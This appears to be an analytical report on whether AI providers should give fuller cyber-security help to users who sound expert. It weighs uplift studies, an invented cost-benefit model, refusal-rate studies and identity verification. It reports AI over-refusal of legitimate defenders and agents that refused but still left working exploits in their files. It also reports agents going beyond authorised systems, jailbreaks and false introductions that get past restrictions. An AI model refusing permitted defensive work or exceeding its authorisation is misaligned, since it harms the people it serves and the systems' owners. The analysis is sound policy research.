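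In 2025, skilled groups probably scaled up their attacks more than novices did, because they knew how to build the system and pick the targets. That advantage should shrink as ready-made agents need less setup. If an agent could do the whole job for anyone, a novice and an expert with the same budget could attack the same number of victims. The novice would have gained more, because they could attack almost none before.

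### New capabilities

Maschmeyer goes further and argues that automation probably makes the most skilled attackers' operations less effective. Intruders have to deceive, and the best state groups stand out for original methods that defenders do not expect. In Maschmeyer's view, language models are good at reproducing patterns from their training data but poor at originality and cunning. Maschmeyer considers these limits intrinsic to the technology, so the highest-stakes operations should benefit least.

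Maschmeyer published this in April 2026. That December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a result that contradicts part of it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes tests on a simulated network with strong security controls, modelled on a company that does sensitive research. Unlike earlier AISI networks, this one had no deliberate route for the attacker to find. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help.

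| Model | Completed attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, rather than just repeating known attacks. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks. This is strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot do the original technical work that skilled intruders do. AISI had spent five months building the network, and the models solved it the first time anyone used it.

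The test does not show whether the models can deceive a defender, because the network's machines had automatic protection but nobody was watching for an intruder or responding to one. AISI says the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network. The test network was small and had no cloud services or real users, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public could not expect the same help.

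The NCSC took a similar view in its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). In the passages that KBY Technologies quotes, the agency warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. It thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that do not meet basic security standards. But it thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks.

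Detection only helps if somebody acts on it in time. Maschmeyer expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because finding intruders means searching large amounts of data. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) covers an article in which Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argues the opposite. He says defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so automated defences will struggle to keep up. Both could be right if AI is better suited to defence but organisations are slow to adopt it.

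None of this measures how much an expert attacker gains. AISI noted that a person steering the agent might improve the results, but it did not test how much the models would help a human attacker. Yu and colleagues' trial suggests what people and agents each contribute. Testers with the agent found 58 flaws that the unaided group missed. The unaided testers found 16 that the agent's users missed, including ten that the researchers rated as high severity and one as critical. Two unaided testers also reached the internal network by a route that none of the agent's users managed. An expert who worked with an agent but also searched independently might find both kinds of flaws.

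The claim that experts gain least is therefore doubtful for new capabilities as well. An agent that can break into a hardened network on its own adds more to a novice's abilities than to a skilled group's. But the group may know how to stay hidden afterwards and which data are worth taking, while the novice may not. The agent's help could then be worth more to the group, even though it improves the group's chance of getting in by less.

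For now, the companies that run the strongest models can restrict who gets this help. The NCSC expects open models, which people can download and run themselves, to reach comparable abilities during 2027.

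## What an expertise filter does to attack and defence

As long as companies can restrict help from the strongest models, they need some way to decide who gets it. An expertise filter is cheap, because it uses only what the user has already typed. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Experts can show their skill in what they write.
2. Novices cannot, or only with more effort than fuller help is worth to them.
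3. Novices gain more from the help than experts do.

If all three are true, the filter withholds help from the people who would gain most from it and gives it to people who would gain very little. It should therefore prevent most of the harm that the help would add.

The premises behind an expertise filter hold only under some conditions. Many experts write brief requests that don't show their expertise, a novice can use a second AI model to sound like an expert, and novices may not gain more than experts from AI help on hard targets.

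Even if every premise is true, the argument has a larger problem. The premises are about novices and experts in general, not attackers in particular, so they apply equally to people who protect systems. By the same reasoning, the filter prevents most of the benefit that the help would give defenders. Justifying the filter requires showing that attackers and defenders differ in a way relevant to the filter.

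### Counting both sides

The harm that AI help adds is a sum over the types of attacker:

Added harm = Σ *n* × *q* × *U* × *D*

Here *n* is the number of attackers of that type who ask for help, *q* is their pass rate (the share who get through the filter), *U* is their uplift, and *D* is the damage from one successful attack. The benefit to defence is the same sum over types of defender, with the value of one defensive success in place of *D*.

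Murray and colleagues model AI-assisted attacks using similar factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage. The formula here counts one attempt per person, so someone who tries ten times counts as ten people.

Consider an invented case in which 1,000 people ask for help with the same kind of task.

| Who asks | Number | Uplift | Pass rate | Added successes if everyone gets help | Added successes with the filter |
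|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert defenders | 290 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 14.5 | 13.05 |
| Novice defenders | 680 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 122.4 | 12.24 |
| Expert attackers | 10 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Novice attackers | 20 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.36 |

The two uplifts match the very uncertain estimates for the easiest attack chain in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues. That trial measured attacks, so using the same figures for defence is a further assumption. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out any help AI gives defenders. The numbers of people and the pass rates are made up.

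Helping everyone adds 4.1 successful attacks and 136.9 defensive successes. With the filter, helping adds only 0.81 successful attacks and 25.3 defensive successes. The filter prevents 80% of the added attacks, but it also prevents 82% of the added defensive successes. A company could do just as well by refusing four in five requests at random.

In this case, the filter is never the best policy, however bad a company thinks attacks are. Compared with helping everyone, it gives up about 112 defensive successes to prevent 3.3 attacks, or 34 for each attack. A company that would accept that trade should not help anyone, because helping everyone produces only 33 defensive successes for each attack, and helping only those who pass the filter produces 31. The best policy is to refuse everyone if an attack is worse than the loss of about 33 defensive successes, and to help everyone if it is less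 bad than that.

Defensive successes also prevent attacks, which the sum leaves out. If more than about 3 in 100 of the lost defensive successes would have stopped an attack of the same size, the filter causes more attacks than it prevents. That is plausible where attackers use familiar methods with known defences. TechTarget reports that uncommon techniques made up less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions in an analysis by Anthropic and the team behind Verizon's annual report on data breaches. A novice defender with good advice could often block a well-known technique by installing an update or closing an unused account.

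### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps everything else as in the invented case.

| Change | Fall in added attack damage | Fall in added defensive successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 82% |
| 3 expert and 27 novice attackers, instead of 10 and 20 | 88% | 82% |
| Coaching raises novice attackers' pass rate from 0.1 to 0.8 | 19% | 82% |
| An expert's attack does ten times the damage of a novice's | 43% | 82% |

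With these pass rates, the share of either side's gain that survives the filter is

0.1 + 0.8*w*

where *w* is the experts' share of that side's gain, counted by damage in the case of attackers. In the original case, *w* is 12% for attackers and 11% for defenders, so the filter treats the two sides almost identically. With only 3 expert attackers, *w* falls to 3% for attackers, and the filter blocks more of the harm than of the benefit. If an expert's attack does ten times the damage, *w* rises to 58%, and most of the harm comes from people the filter lets through.

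If attackers and defenders have the same pass rates and uplifts, and skill doesn't affect how much a success matters, the filter improves the balance only if a larger share of attackers than defenders are novices. In the original case, 67% of attackers and 70% of defenders are novices, so the filter makes the balance slightly worse. If 27 of the 30 attackers (90%) are novices instead, the filter raises the number of defensive successes per attack from 27 to 41. In that case, it is also the best of the three policies for a company that considers one attack as bad as losing between 25 and 41 defensive successes.

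Coaching matters so much because it can raise the pass rate for attackers without raising it for defenders. If novice defenders used it as much as novice attackers did, the defensive gain would also fall by only 19%, and the filter would have little effect on anyone. But attackers expect refusals and have a reason to look for ways around them, while a shop owner who gets a vague answer about a server may assume the model can't give a better one.

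The filter reduces added attacks and added defensive successes by similar proportions even without the third premise, that novices gain most. In the Hack The Box competition, which SecurityBrief UK also covered, the top teams gained most in speed. If the uplifts are reversed, to 0.18 for experts and 0.05 for novices, the filter reduces added attacks by 39% and added defensive successes by 42%. Both reductions are smaller than when novices gain most, but they are still similar. The same would be true if agents brought larger gains. With uplifts of 0.9 for novices and 0.2 for experts, the reductions are 82% and 83%, though nearly five times as many successes are at stake on each side.

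The best argument for the filter may be that AI help could attract new attackers, which the sum leaves out. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with getting started. Suppose that freely available help tempts another 20 novices to attack who would not otherwise have tried, and that 28% of them succeed. They add 5.6 attacks, more than all the attackers in the original case. If the filter deters all 20, it prevents 92% of all the attacks that AI help adds. The same help could also encourage people to start securing systems they would otherwise have left alone, and it is hard to say which group would grow more.

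### Are attackers mostly novices?

The best evidence on ordinary cybercriminals comes from their own forums. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a collection of more than 100 million posts for discussions of AI. They found 97,895 relevant threads posted between ChatGPT's release and December 2025, and read 3,203 of them closely. They later extended the study to July 2026.

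Hughes and colleagues describe cybercrime as a business in which technical skill earns respect but is not very important. Most cybercrime relies on scripts, website templates and other materials that somebody else made, and much of the work is administration and customer service. If this description is right, most of these criminals are novices at the technical tasks people would bring to an AI model, which is an argument for the filter.

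However, Hughes and colleagues also found that beginners had gained little from AI. Beginners had less use for AI-written code than for scripts they could download, and AI mostly saved time for people who could already program. One forum member warned that without a basic understanding of code, "you won't know what part of the code broke". If novice attackers in the invented case gain only 5 percentage points rather than 18, the filter prevents 63% of the added attacks and still removes 82% of the benefit to defenders.

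AI companies' existing restrictions may partly explain why beginners gained so little. Hughes and colleagues report that from late 2024, forum members found it increasingly hard to get working jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. The ones they did get often stopped working within a week. Members turned to older models that they could run themselves, but these were slower and less useful. This is good evidence that making help harder to get can deter unskilled criminals, but weaker evidence for an expertise filter, because most of these restrictions depend on what a person asks for, not on how skilled the person seems.

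The forums are also an imperfect sample of attackers. Anyone can join them, so they probably contain a larger share of beginners than private criminal groups or state agencies do. Many posters may not be attackers at all. Most of the success stories about AI coding came from members' ordinary jobs or hobbies. People who had found a profitable use for AI might have kept quiet about it, although Hughes and colleagues argue that somebody would probably have started selling tools or guides based on it.

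*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on the dark-web forum Dread, also gives only partial support to the idea that AI makes crime easier for everyone. It divides fraud into six stages. The stages of carrying out the fraud and extracting the money together had only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000. Fraudsters discussed AI far more in connection with building up their capabilities. Fraud differs from hacking, but Hughes and colleagues describe a similar pattern, with much more talk about AI than use of it in the crime itself.

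In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and what harm resulted or could have resulted. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. In the second half, more attackers with low or middling skill used the model during live intrusions, not just to prepare for them. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

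This sample has the opposite problem to the forums. It includes only attackers who used Claude, were caught by Anthropic, and left enough detail to analyse. Skilled attackers who split their work into innocent-looking requests are more likely to be missing. The study is therefore better evidence that low-skilled attackers have begun using AI in real intrusions than it is of how many attackers are low-skilled.

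The two studies can both be right about beginners. Agents can now solve exercises that nearly everyone failed in 2025, even when the person running them knows nothing about security, but criminals may not be using them well yet. Hughes and colleagues call laboratory demonstrations a poor guide to what criminals adopt, and as late as 2026 they found many newcomers complaining that AI tools gave them nothing useful. If newcomers learn to use these agents well, the filter could prevent more harm, but it would also withhold more help from novice defenders, who can use the same agents.

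The filter's effect depends on the share of novices among defenders as well as attackers, and evidence on defenders is even scarcer. Nearly every small business, school and charity has a website or some accounts to protect, and few employ a security specialist. The people who look after these systems could easily outnumber professional testers and analysts by twenty to one. About 95% of defenders would then be novices, and the filter would improve the balance only if novices made up more than 95% of attackers, not just a majority.

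### How much more damage experts do

The filter lets most skilled attackers through, so its usefulness also depends on whether they do more damage than unskilled ones. Murray and colleagues modelled nine attack scenarios, which give some idea of the range of damage.

| Attacker | Typical resources | Examples of what is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur working alone | Up to $1,000 and several days | Real invoice frauds of $470,000 and $2.8 million |
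| Criminal group of about ten experienced people | About $1 million | An average ransom of about $100,000 from a small firm or $1 million from a large one |
| Leading state-level hacking institution | Far larger | A power cut for about a million customers, with losses in the billions |

Damage does not rise steadily with skill in these cases. The amateurs' email frauds brought in more than the professional group would expect from a small firm. Those frauds reached the courts or the news, so a typical amateur probably makes much less. A ransom figure also excludes the victim's lost business and repair costs, which can be much larger. Even so, with the same skill, the professional group earns ten times as much from a large firm as from a small one, so the choice of victim matters a great deal.

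A state-level attacker could do far more damage. If an expert's attack does a thousand times the damage of a novice's, the filter in the invented case prevents only 11% of the added harm, barely more than the 10% of experts who fail it by mistake. Murray and colleagues warn that data on attacks by attacker type are rare, and they advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. We therefore cannot tell from the scenarios whether a factor of 1, 10 or 1,000 is closest to the average. A single state-level attack would outweigh thousands of ordinary ransoms, though, so the average depends heavily on how many state-level attackers use a commercial model and would gain anything from it.

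In a study of banned accounts, Guru and colleagues took technical skill out of their risk score and correlated skill with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill explained about 8% of the variation in the rest. What the attackers used AI for was more informative. The 54 who used it for lateral movement (moving between machines inside a network) had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But the score measures how worried a defender should be about someone's use of AI, not the money or data that victims lost, so skill could still be strongly linked to damage.

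Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes large thefts by both spies and criminals. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and took more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. People who seemed to belong to a criminal collective called ShinyHunters stole millions of payment-card records from a technology provider and got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. The criminals took more records, but the spies were also after drone designs and officials' private messages, and the number of records is a poor measure of what those are worth in a war.

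Anthropic concludes from its cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The ShinyHunters cases only partly support this, because some of these criminals were clearly skilled. One ran ten cloud servers that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys left in the code. Another broke into two companies and extorted them, and claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to those same companies. A person with that record would pass almost any test of expertise. These are the most notable cases Anthropic found, so they show how much damage such attackers can do rather than how much they usually do.

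Reversing the filter to refuse people who show expertise would fail, even if experts do most of the damage, because an expert can easily write like a beginner. Attackers would leave out the technical detail, and honest experts who kept it in would get less help.

### A lone administrator and a student

Refusing a novice defender does far more harm in some cases than in others, although the invented case treats all 680 as identical. For example, someone who manages a small company's computers along with several other duties might notice late one evening that files are disappearing and that an unfamiliar account keeps coming back after being deleted. They paste a command they found on the server into a chat and ask what it does and how somebody could still be getting in. An attacker might also ask this question about persistence, and nothing in the wording suggests expertise.

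Time matters more here than in most requests. Anthropic describes one intruder who went from a stolen access key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, bulk data theft began within hours of first access. If the model asks several questions to test the administrator's knowledge, or gives only general advice about passwords, the intruder may have finished by the time the administrator finds help elsewhere. The intruder probably already knows how the persistence mechanism works, so withholding the explanation mainly hurts the victim.

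A model should probably advise the administrator to call a professional, but small firms often have nobody to call at night. The administrator's alternative may be a search engine and guesswork. Their uplift could then be well above 18 percentage points, and one success could save the company.

On any one occasion, the filter harms a student less than it harms the administrator. A student with a lab exercise due next week has a teacher, course notes and time, and so can manage fairly well without the model. Failing one exercise also harms nobody else. If the invented case weighted each success by its true value, most student successes would count for much less than the administrator's.

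The filter could do more harm over several years, because expert defenders start as students. Students can study until their questions sound expert, and the filter may encourage some to do so, but by then they would need the help less. In the invented case, help is worth 18 percentage points to somebody who cannot get it and 5 to somebody who can.

Some students whom an AI model refuses might look for help on cybercrime forums, though this won't usually happen. Those who do will find ready-made attack tools and people who encourage their use. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to these forums valued the company and sense of identity as much as the technical knowledge. The effect would be small in most cases, but some novices refused as possible attackers could become attackers partly because of the refusal.

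### Experts who ask outside their field

The hardest case for the filter is an expert asking about something they do not know. Suppose a network engineer with twenty years' experience, who has never done any reverse engineering, finds a suspicious program. The engineer will ask the AI model about the program rather than about networks, because the program is what they need help with.

Researchers choose the tasks in a trial and give them to everyone, but outside a trial people choose what to ask. Experts have more reason to ask about tasks they find hard, so their average uplift across all the tasks in a trial may be much lower than their uplift on the requests they actually send.

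Here is an invented example in which an expert's average uplift is the familiar 5 percentage points.

| The expert's tasks | Share of tasks | Success alone | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside their field | 80% | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| Outside their field | 20% | 20% | 41% | 21 points |
| All tasks | 100% | 80% | 85% | 5 points |

If the expert asks for help only outside their field, the uplift on those requests is 21 points, more than the novices' 18. Novices also choose what to ask, but they are weak at most of the tasks, so their choice affects their average less.

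Real experts also ask for help with familiar work. The experienced forum members whom Hughes and colleagues studied mostly used AI instead of searching for error messages or looking up details of a programming language, which are routine jobs they could have finished anyway. If half of an expert's requests are like these and half are outside their field, the average uplift in the example is 11 points, still more than twice the average across all the expert's tasks.

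The filter can judge such a person in two ways. A strict version tests for skill in the particular task and correctly classes the network engineer as a novice at it. But it then refuses a capable defender when help would make the most difference, even though the engineer could probably use a good answer faster than a beginner could. A lenient version accepts the engineer's general fluency as evidence of expertise and gives full help, but it must then do the same for an experienced intruder who is stuck on an unfamiliar system.

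If every expert's uplift were 21 points in the invented case of 1,000 people, the lenient version of the filter, which passes 90% of experts, would cut added attacks by 61%. The remaining 2.25 would be nearly three times the earlier figure. A strict version that passes only 30% of experts would cut both added attacks and added defensive successes by 83%. Neither version does much to separate attack from defence.

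Some skilled intruders use AI in this way. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic reports that an attacker broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to thousands of its customers. The attacker used Claude to identify and understand the company's developer and sign-in interfaces, then to build tools that exported the data in bulk. This person already knew how to break into companies, but every new victim has systems that an outsider has never seen. Anthropic says that AI makes even obscure configurations easy to understand and exploit. A trial that gave this attacker a standard hacking exercise might have found almost no uplift, because the exercise would not have included the work they needed help with.

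## How AI models and providers respond to expert-sounding users

An expertise filter works only if the model can recognise expertise in a conversation, the model gives fuller answers to people it takes for experts, and the provider wants it to do so. Any of these conditions could hold without the others.

### Judging expertise from text

The most informative test of how accurately models judge users' expertise used conversations about shopping. Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2025), in *RecQuest*, collected 515 conversations in which people used a chat assistant to choose a bicycle, laptop, camera, smartwatch or pair of running shoes. Each person first took a test of 30 factual statements about the product. The researchers classed roughly the bottom fifth as novices, the top fifth as experts and the rest as intermediate, then had language models assign people to these levels from the transcripts.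 Models given only instructions were right 21% to 49% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. The best model trained for the task reached 52%, largely by labelling people intermediate. Since about three fifths of people should fall in that group, a model that always answered "intermediate" might have done better.

The transcripts contained little evidence the models could use to tell experts from novices. Experts averaged 17 words per message and novices 14, and experts mentioned about nine specific product features per conversation, compared with seven for novices. Differences that small reveal almost nothing about one person's expertise. Security conversations may reveal more, since someone debugging an exploit has more chances to show knowledge than someone buying shoes.

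People's ratings of their own expertise only weakly matched their test scores, and self-described experts found the right product less often than self-described novices (36% against 44%). They had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so a model can't fully trust what even honest users say about their skill.

Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, report a better figure, but for an easier test. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate users' expertise in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. When three of the researchers rated 50 conversations each, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with them at least 70% of the time on a three-level scale. Nobody tested what the users knew, so this shows only that the model's ratings were similar to the researchers'. GPT-4 Turbo also put 77% of all users in the lowest two of its five levels, and two raters who both rate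 most users low can often agree by chance.

Asking users questions seems to help models judge their expertise. *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) used exam questions as users' opening messages and had models choose among five levels of expertise. From the opening message alone, the models were right 16% to 22% of the time, which is about chance. This was almost inevitable because the same question could come from a novice in one trial and an expert in another. The setup is a fair imitation of a user pasting in a question found online. When the model asked follow-up questions, usually just one, its accuracy with human participants rose to between 56% and 77%.

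But Cao and Huang assigned each participant a level of expertise to play, gave them notes on the concepts that someone at that level would know, and counted the model as correct when it named that level. If a novice used the notes to pass as an expert, the study would therefore count the model as correct for naming them an expert, which is the mistake an expertise filter needs to avoid. The result shows that models can often tell what level of expertise a person is presenting, which can differ from the level they have.

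The cues a model uses can make imitation even easier. Gallaba, Arabat and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational Development Environments*, describe AlignMind, a tool that asks people questions to work out what software they need. After each message, one part of the tool classes the user as a novice, intermediate or expert, so that the rest can avoid burying beginners in jargon. Its instructions have a language model check for these cues:

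- expressions of goodwill
- references to prior expertise
- organised information
- metaphors
- fluency
- the number of words, long words and negations

Most of these are stylistic. Chatbots tend to write long, friendly, well-organised messages, so a novice who asked a chatbot to rewrite a request would do better on most of the list without adding any technical facts. A false job title would probably count as a reference to prior expertise. An expert who writes a terse request would get almost no credit.

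Gallaba and colleagues examined the quality and cost of the tool's results and whether those results matched the conversation. They did not examine how often the tool judged expertise correctly. That omission is reasonable for their purpose, because a wrong guess only makes an explanation too hard or too simple. A wrong guess would matter much more if it decided who could get a working exploit.

### Whether the answers change

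In everyday use, chat assistants don't seem to save their advanced answers for experts. Palta and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo guess how expert each user was from Copilot's replies alone. In 57% of conversations, the replies suggested a more expert user than the person's own messages did, and in 4% they suggested a less expert one. The conversations covered subjects such as programming, business and creative writing, where there is little reason for a model to withhold advanced answers.

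AI models may be more likely to refuse security requests from users who sound like experts. Campbell and colleagues measured how often three models refused the 2,390 requests from the student defence competition, counting vague answers as refusals. All of the requests came from defenders, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of those that did not.

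The attack words may not have caused these refusals. Campbell and colleagues identified the words by keyword search, and requests that contain them may also be about riskier tasks. Predictions of refusal based only on attack words and authorisation were little better than chance, while those based on the overall meaning of the request were much more accurate.

The researchers also tested the effect of authorisation more directly, by removing the statements of authorisation from the refused requests. The refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of the fall could be luck, since a model that refuses a request once may answer it on a second attempt, even with the same wording.

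The study's highest refusal rate was 50%, for requests with both attack words and authorisation. The published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests and that the models refused five, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

Attack vocabulary is a poor measure of expertise, because beginners can use words like "exploit" too. But professionals can hardly avoid these words, so a model that treats them as a warning sign will often refuse the people an expertise filter is supposed to favour.

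The three models in that study (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) date from 2024. Saebo and colleagues tested five newer models by putting different introductions before the same requests. The users described included a student with a lab assignment, a member of the software's security team, a penetration tester with a client's written authorisation, and someone measuring the model's abilities. They classed analysis and the two lowest grades of proof of concept as lower-risk, and the two highest grades and all exploits as higher-risk.

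| Model | Without an introduction | With an introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Helped with 39 of 73 lower-risk requests | Helped with 27 to 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Refused 42 of 77 higher-risk requests | Refused 16 to 39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | Little change |

Stating a legitimate purpose can backfire, depending on the model. Opus 5.5 gave honest users less harmless help when they stated one, and it refused every higher-risk request with or without a stated purpose. An attacker could have got more dangerous help from GPT-5.6 Terra by typing a false introduction. Saebo and colleagues ran each request only once per introduction, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

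None of the introductions showed any skill. To measure the effect of demonstrated expertise, researchers would have to send the same task with the same stated purpose in a beginner's words and in an expert's, and none of these studies did that. Researchers would also have to control for the earlier conversation, because *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that it changes how models answer the same security request.

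The provider's safeguards, rather than the model itself, often determine whether a request is refused. In Saebo and colleagues' main test, seven closed models, which people can use only through a provider, produced 5,614 refusals. In 99.5% of these, the provider's content filter stopped the work or a different model took over. Even a model that recognised experts perfectly could not help them if a filter stopped the work first. GPT-6.1 Sol's refusals all came from such a filter, and the introductions had little effect on it, which suggests that the filter gave little weight to what users said about themselves.

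Real expertise didn't get Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the urgent help it needed in July 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation, as Saebo and colleagues recount. Hugging Face found that leading models refused to assist with critical defensive work, so it switched to open models it could run itself.

### What providers ask for

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies partly on stated context, such as a job title, and partly on how dangerous the output would be. Its method of imagining everyone who might send a message can also account for demonstrated expertise, because a message only a specialist would write comes from a different group of people than one anybody might write. However, those specialists include skilled attackers.

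For riskier security work, Anthropic relies mainly on checks outside the conversation. Its Cyber Verification Program gives approved users fuller help, in three tiers. Anthropic asks applicants to say who they are and whom they work for, describe their security work, and promise that they have certain security controls in place. People who apply as individuals, such as independent researchers, can get only the "Defense" tier, however skilled they are.

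Anthropic says users don't need verification to have Claude review code, fix known problems or sort through security alerts. Anthropic (2026) also told a user by email that ransomware development would stay blocked whatever their status in the programme. Verification therefore matters for work whose danger falls between these two, such as checking whether an exploit works or running an authorised penetration test.

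OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, works similarly. OpenAI considers an applicant's verified identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen security more widely. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check. Since September 2026 they have also had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, which makes it harder for someone else to take over an approved account.

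Neither company lists how a user sounds in a chat among these requirements, but skill may still count in an application. Under an earlier version of OpenAI's guidance for its programme, applicants might have to describe their organisation's "cybersecurity capabilities". AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, guessed from the early members of Anthropic's programme that the company favours people with public work tied to an organisation, such as credited vulnerabilities or conference talks. If that is right, Anthropic is using prior work as a signal in a form that is harder for someone else to claim, because the company can check the name on it. This would also favour established researchers over students and small-firm owners, who rarely have anything to publish.

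Unlike demonstrated expertise, identity checks can separate people by intent. A signal can do this only if giving it is a greater burden for attackers than for defenders. An honest tester loses little by showing a passport, while an attacker who shows one becomes much easier for the police to find later.

Identity checks won't perfectly separate attackers from legitimate users. Some attackers will use stolen documents, and others will use their own because they are confident they won't be caught. Goldberg and Martin, the security professionals who extorted companies with ransomware, could presumably have passed an identity check. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI accepts that its measures will not prevent all misuse.

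Verification also takes time. AppSec Santa describes a researcher who was blocked in the morning and approved about three hours later. That is quick for a research project, but one intruder in Anthropic's case reports took over a company's cloud systems in about the same time.

### Grading help by its output

A provider could also decide how much help to give based on what the answer would let someone do. A simple version could follow the three steps in Saebo and colleagues' benchmark, CyberDualEval. Everyone could get security analysis, verified users could also get proofs of concept, and exploits would need the strictest checks. Proofs of concept are the hardest to set rules for, because the benchmark's four grades of them cover such different things.

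| Grade | What the proof of concept provides | Who could turn it into an attack | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw exists, such as a crash | An expert exploit developer | 99 |
| 2 | Limited control over the program | A seasoned vulnerability researcher | 58 |
| 3 | A dangerous capability that still needs some work | An experienced offensive security engineer | 80 |
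| 4 | An attack that works after trivial changes | A competent engineer or even a basic operator | 193 |

The third column shows why this approach could replace part of an expertise filter. A novice attacker can't do much with a grade-1 proof, so a provider can limit what novices gain without working out who is a novice. A novice defender can still use the proof to test a repair.

Filtering by expertise and grading by output also lead to different mistakes. A model that filters by expertise would give a skilled intruder a finished exploit but might refuse to explain a suspicious command to a small company's administrator. A model that grades by output would explain the command to either of them but refuse to write the exploit. The main weakness of grading by output is that a skilled intruder may need only an explanation. For example, someone who has copied a company's code could ask what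 flaws the code has and write the exploit alone.

Even a crude rule based on the type of output requested does fairly well on CyberDualEval. A provider that answered every request for analysis and refused everything else would help with 430 of the 587 lower-risk requests (73%) and refuse all 703 higher-risk ones. GPT-6 Astra behaved almost exactly like this, refusing only five of the requests for analysis. However, the rule would also refuse the other 157 lower-risk requests, which were for proofs of concept that defenders could have used fairly safely.

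No closed model in the test was good at telling lower-risk proofs from higher-risk ones. Five of the seven refused all of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk proofs (93%) than the higher-risk ones (76%). People find the grading difficult too. When two of the benchmark's experts graded the same proof, they chose the same grade about half the time, and in about one in six cases they disagreed about whether it was lower-risk or higher-risk.

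Open models weaken any such limit, because an attacker can get the analysis from a closed model and the exploit from an open one. The three open models in the test almost never refused, and they completed 59% to 64% of the higher-risk requests that the researchers could check. But a low-grade proof may not help open models much. In nine tasks where the researchers supplied a grade-1 proof, neither of the two open models they tried produced a working exploit.

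### When another program writes the prompts

Security requests increasingly come from agents working on somebody's behalf. If a novice and an expert both tell the same agent to test a server, it may send the model nearly identical requests. The vocabulary and precision of those requests, and the answers to follow-up questions, then reflect the agent's abilities and are very weak evidence of the person's skill.

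Stated context is also less informative when an agent sends the requests. A developer can write once that the agent is authorised to analyse threats, and the agent will include that sentence in every request, whether or not it is true each time. Campbell and colleagues warn that such a sentence might even make refusals more common. Refusing an agent can also do more damage than refusing a person, who would notice and look for help elsewhere. An agent might report that it had finished and leave the system exposed.

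Providers can still judge how dangerous the output is, but when they judge it matters more, because an agent can build something harmful before anyone reviews its final answer. Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra refused in the end but had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its files. A provider that grades help by output therefore has to check the work as it happens. GPT-6 Astra's filter avoided this problem by stopping 863 of its 865 refused tasks immediately, but a filter that acts this early has to rely on the request, because there is no output to grade yet.

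For agents, verified identity is a better signal than conversational skill because it is tied to an account rather than a writing style. OpenAI's approved customers can request Daybreak access through a setting in their software, so the company can still connect an agent's work to a customer it has checked. This connection does not show that the agent has permission for everything it does. In Yu and colleagues' trial, most of the testers who used an agent went beyond the systems they were allowed to attack. To catch this, a provider would need to compare the agent's actions with a list of the systems whose owners had agreed to the test.
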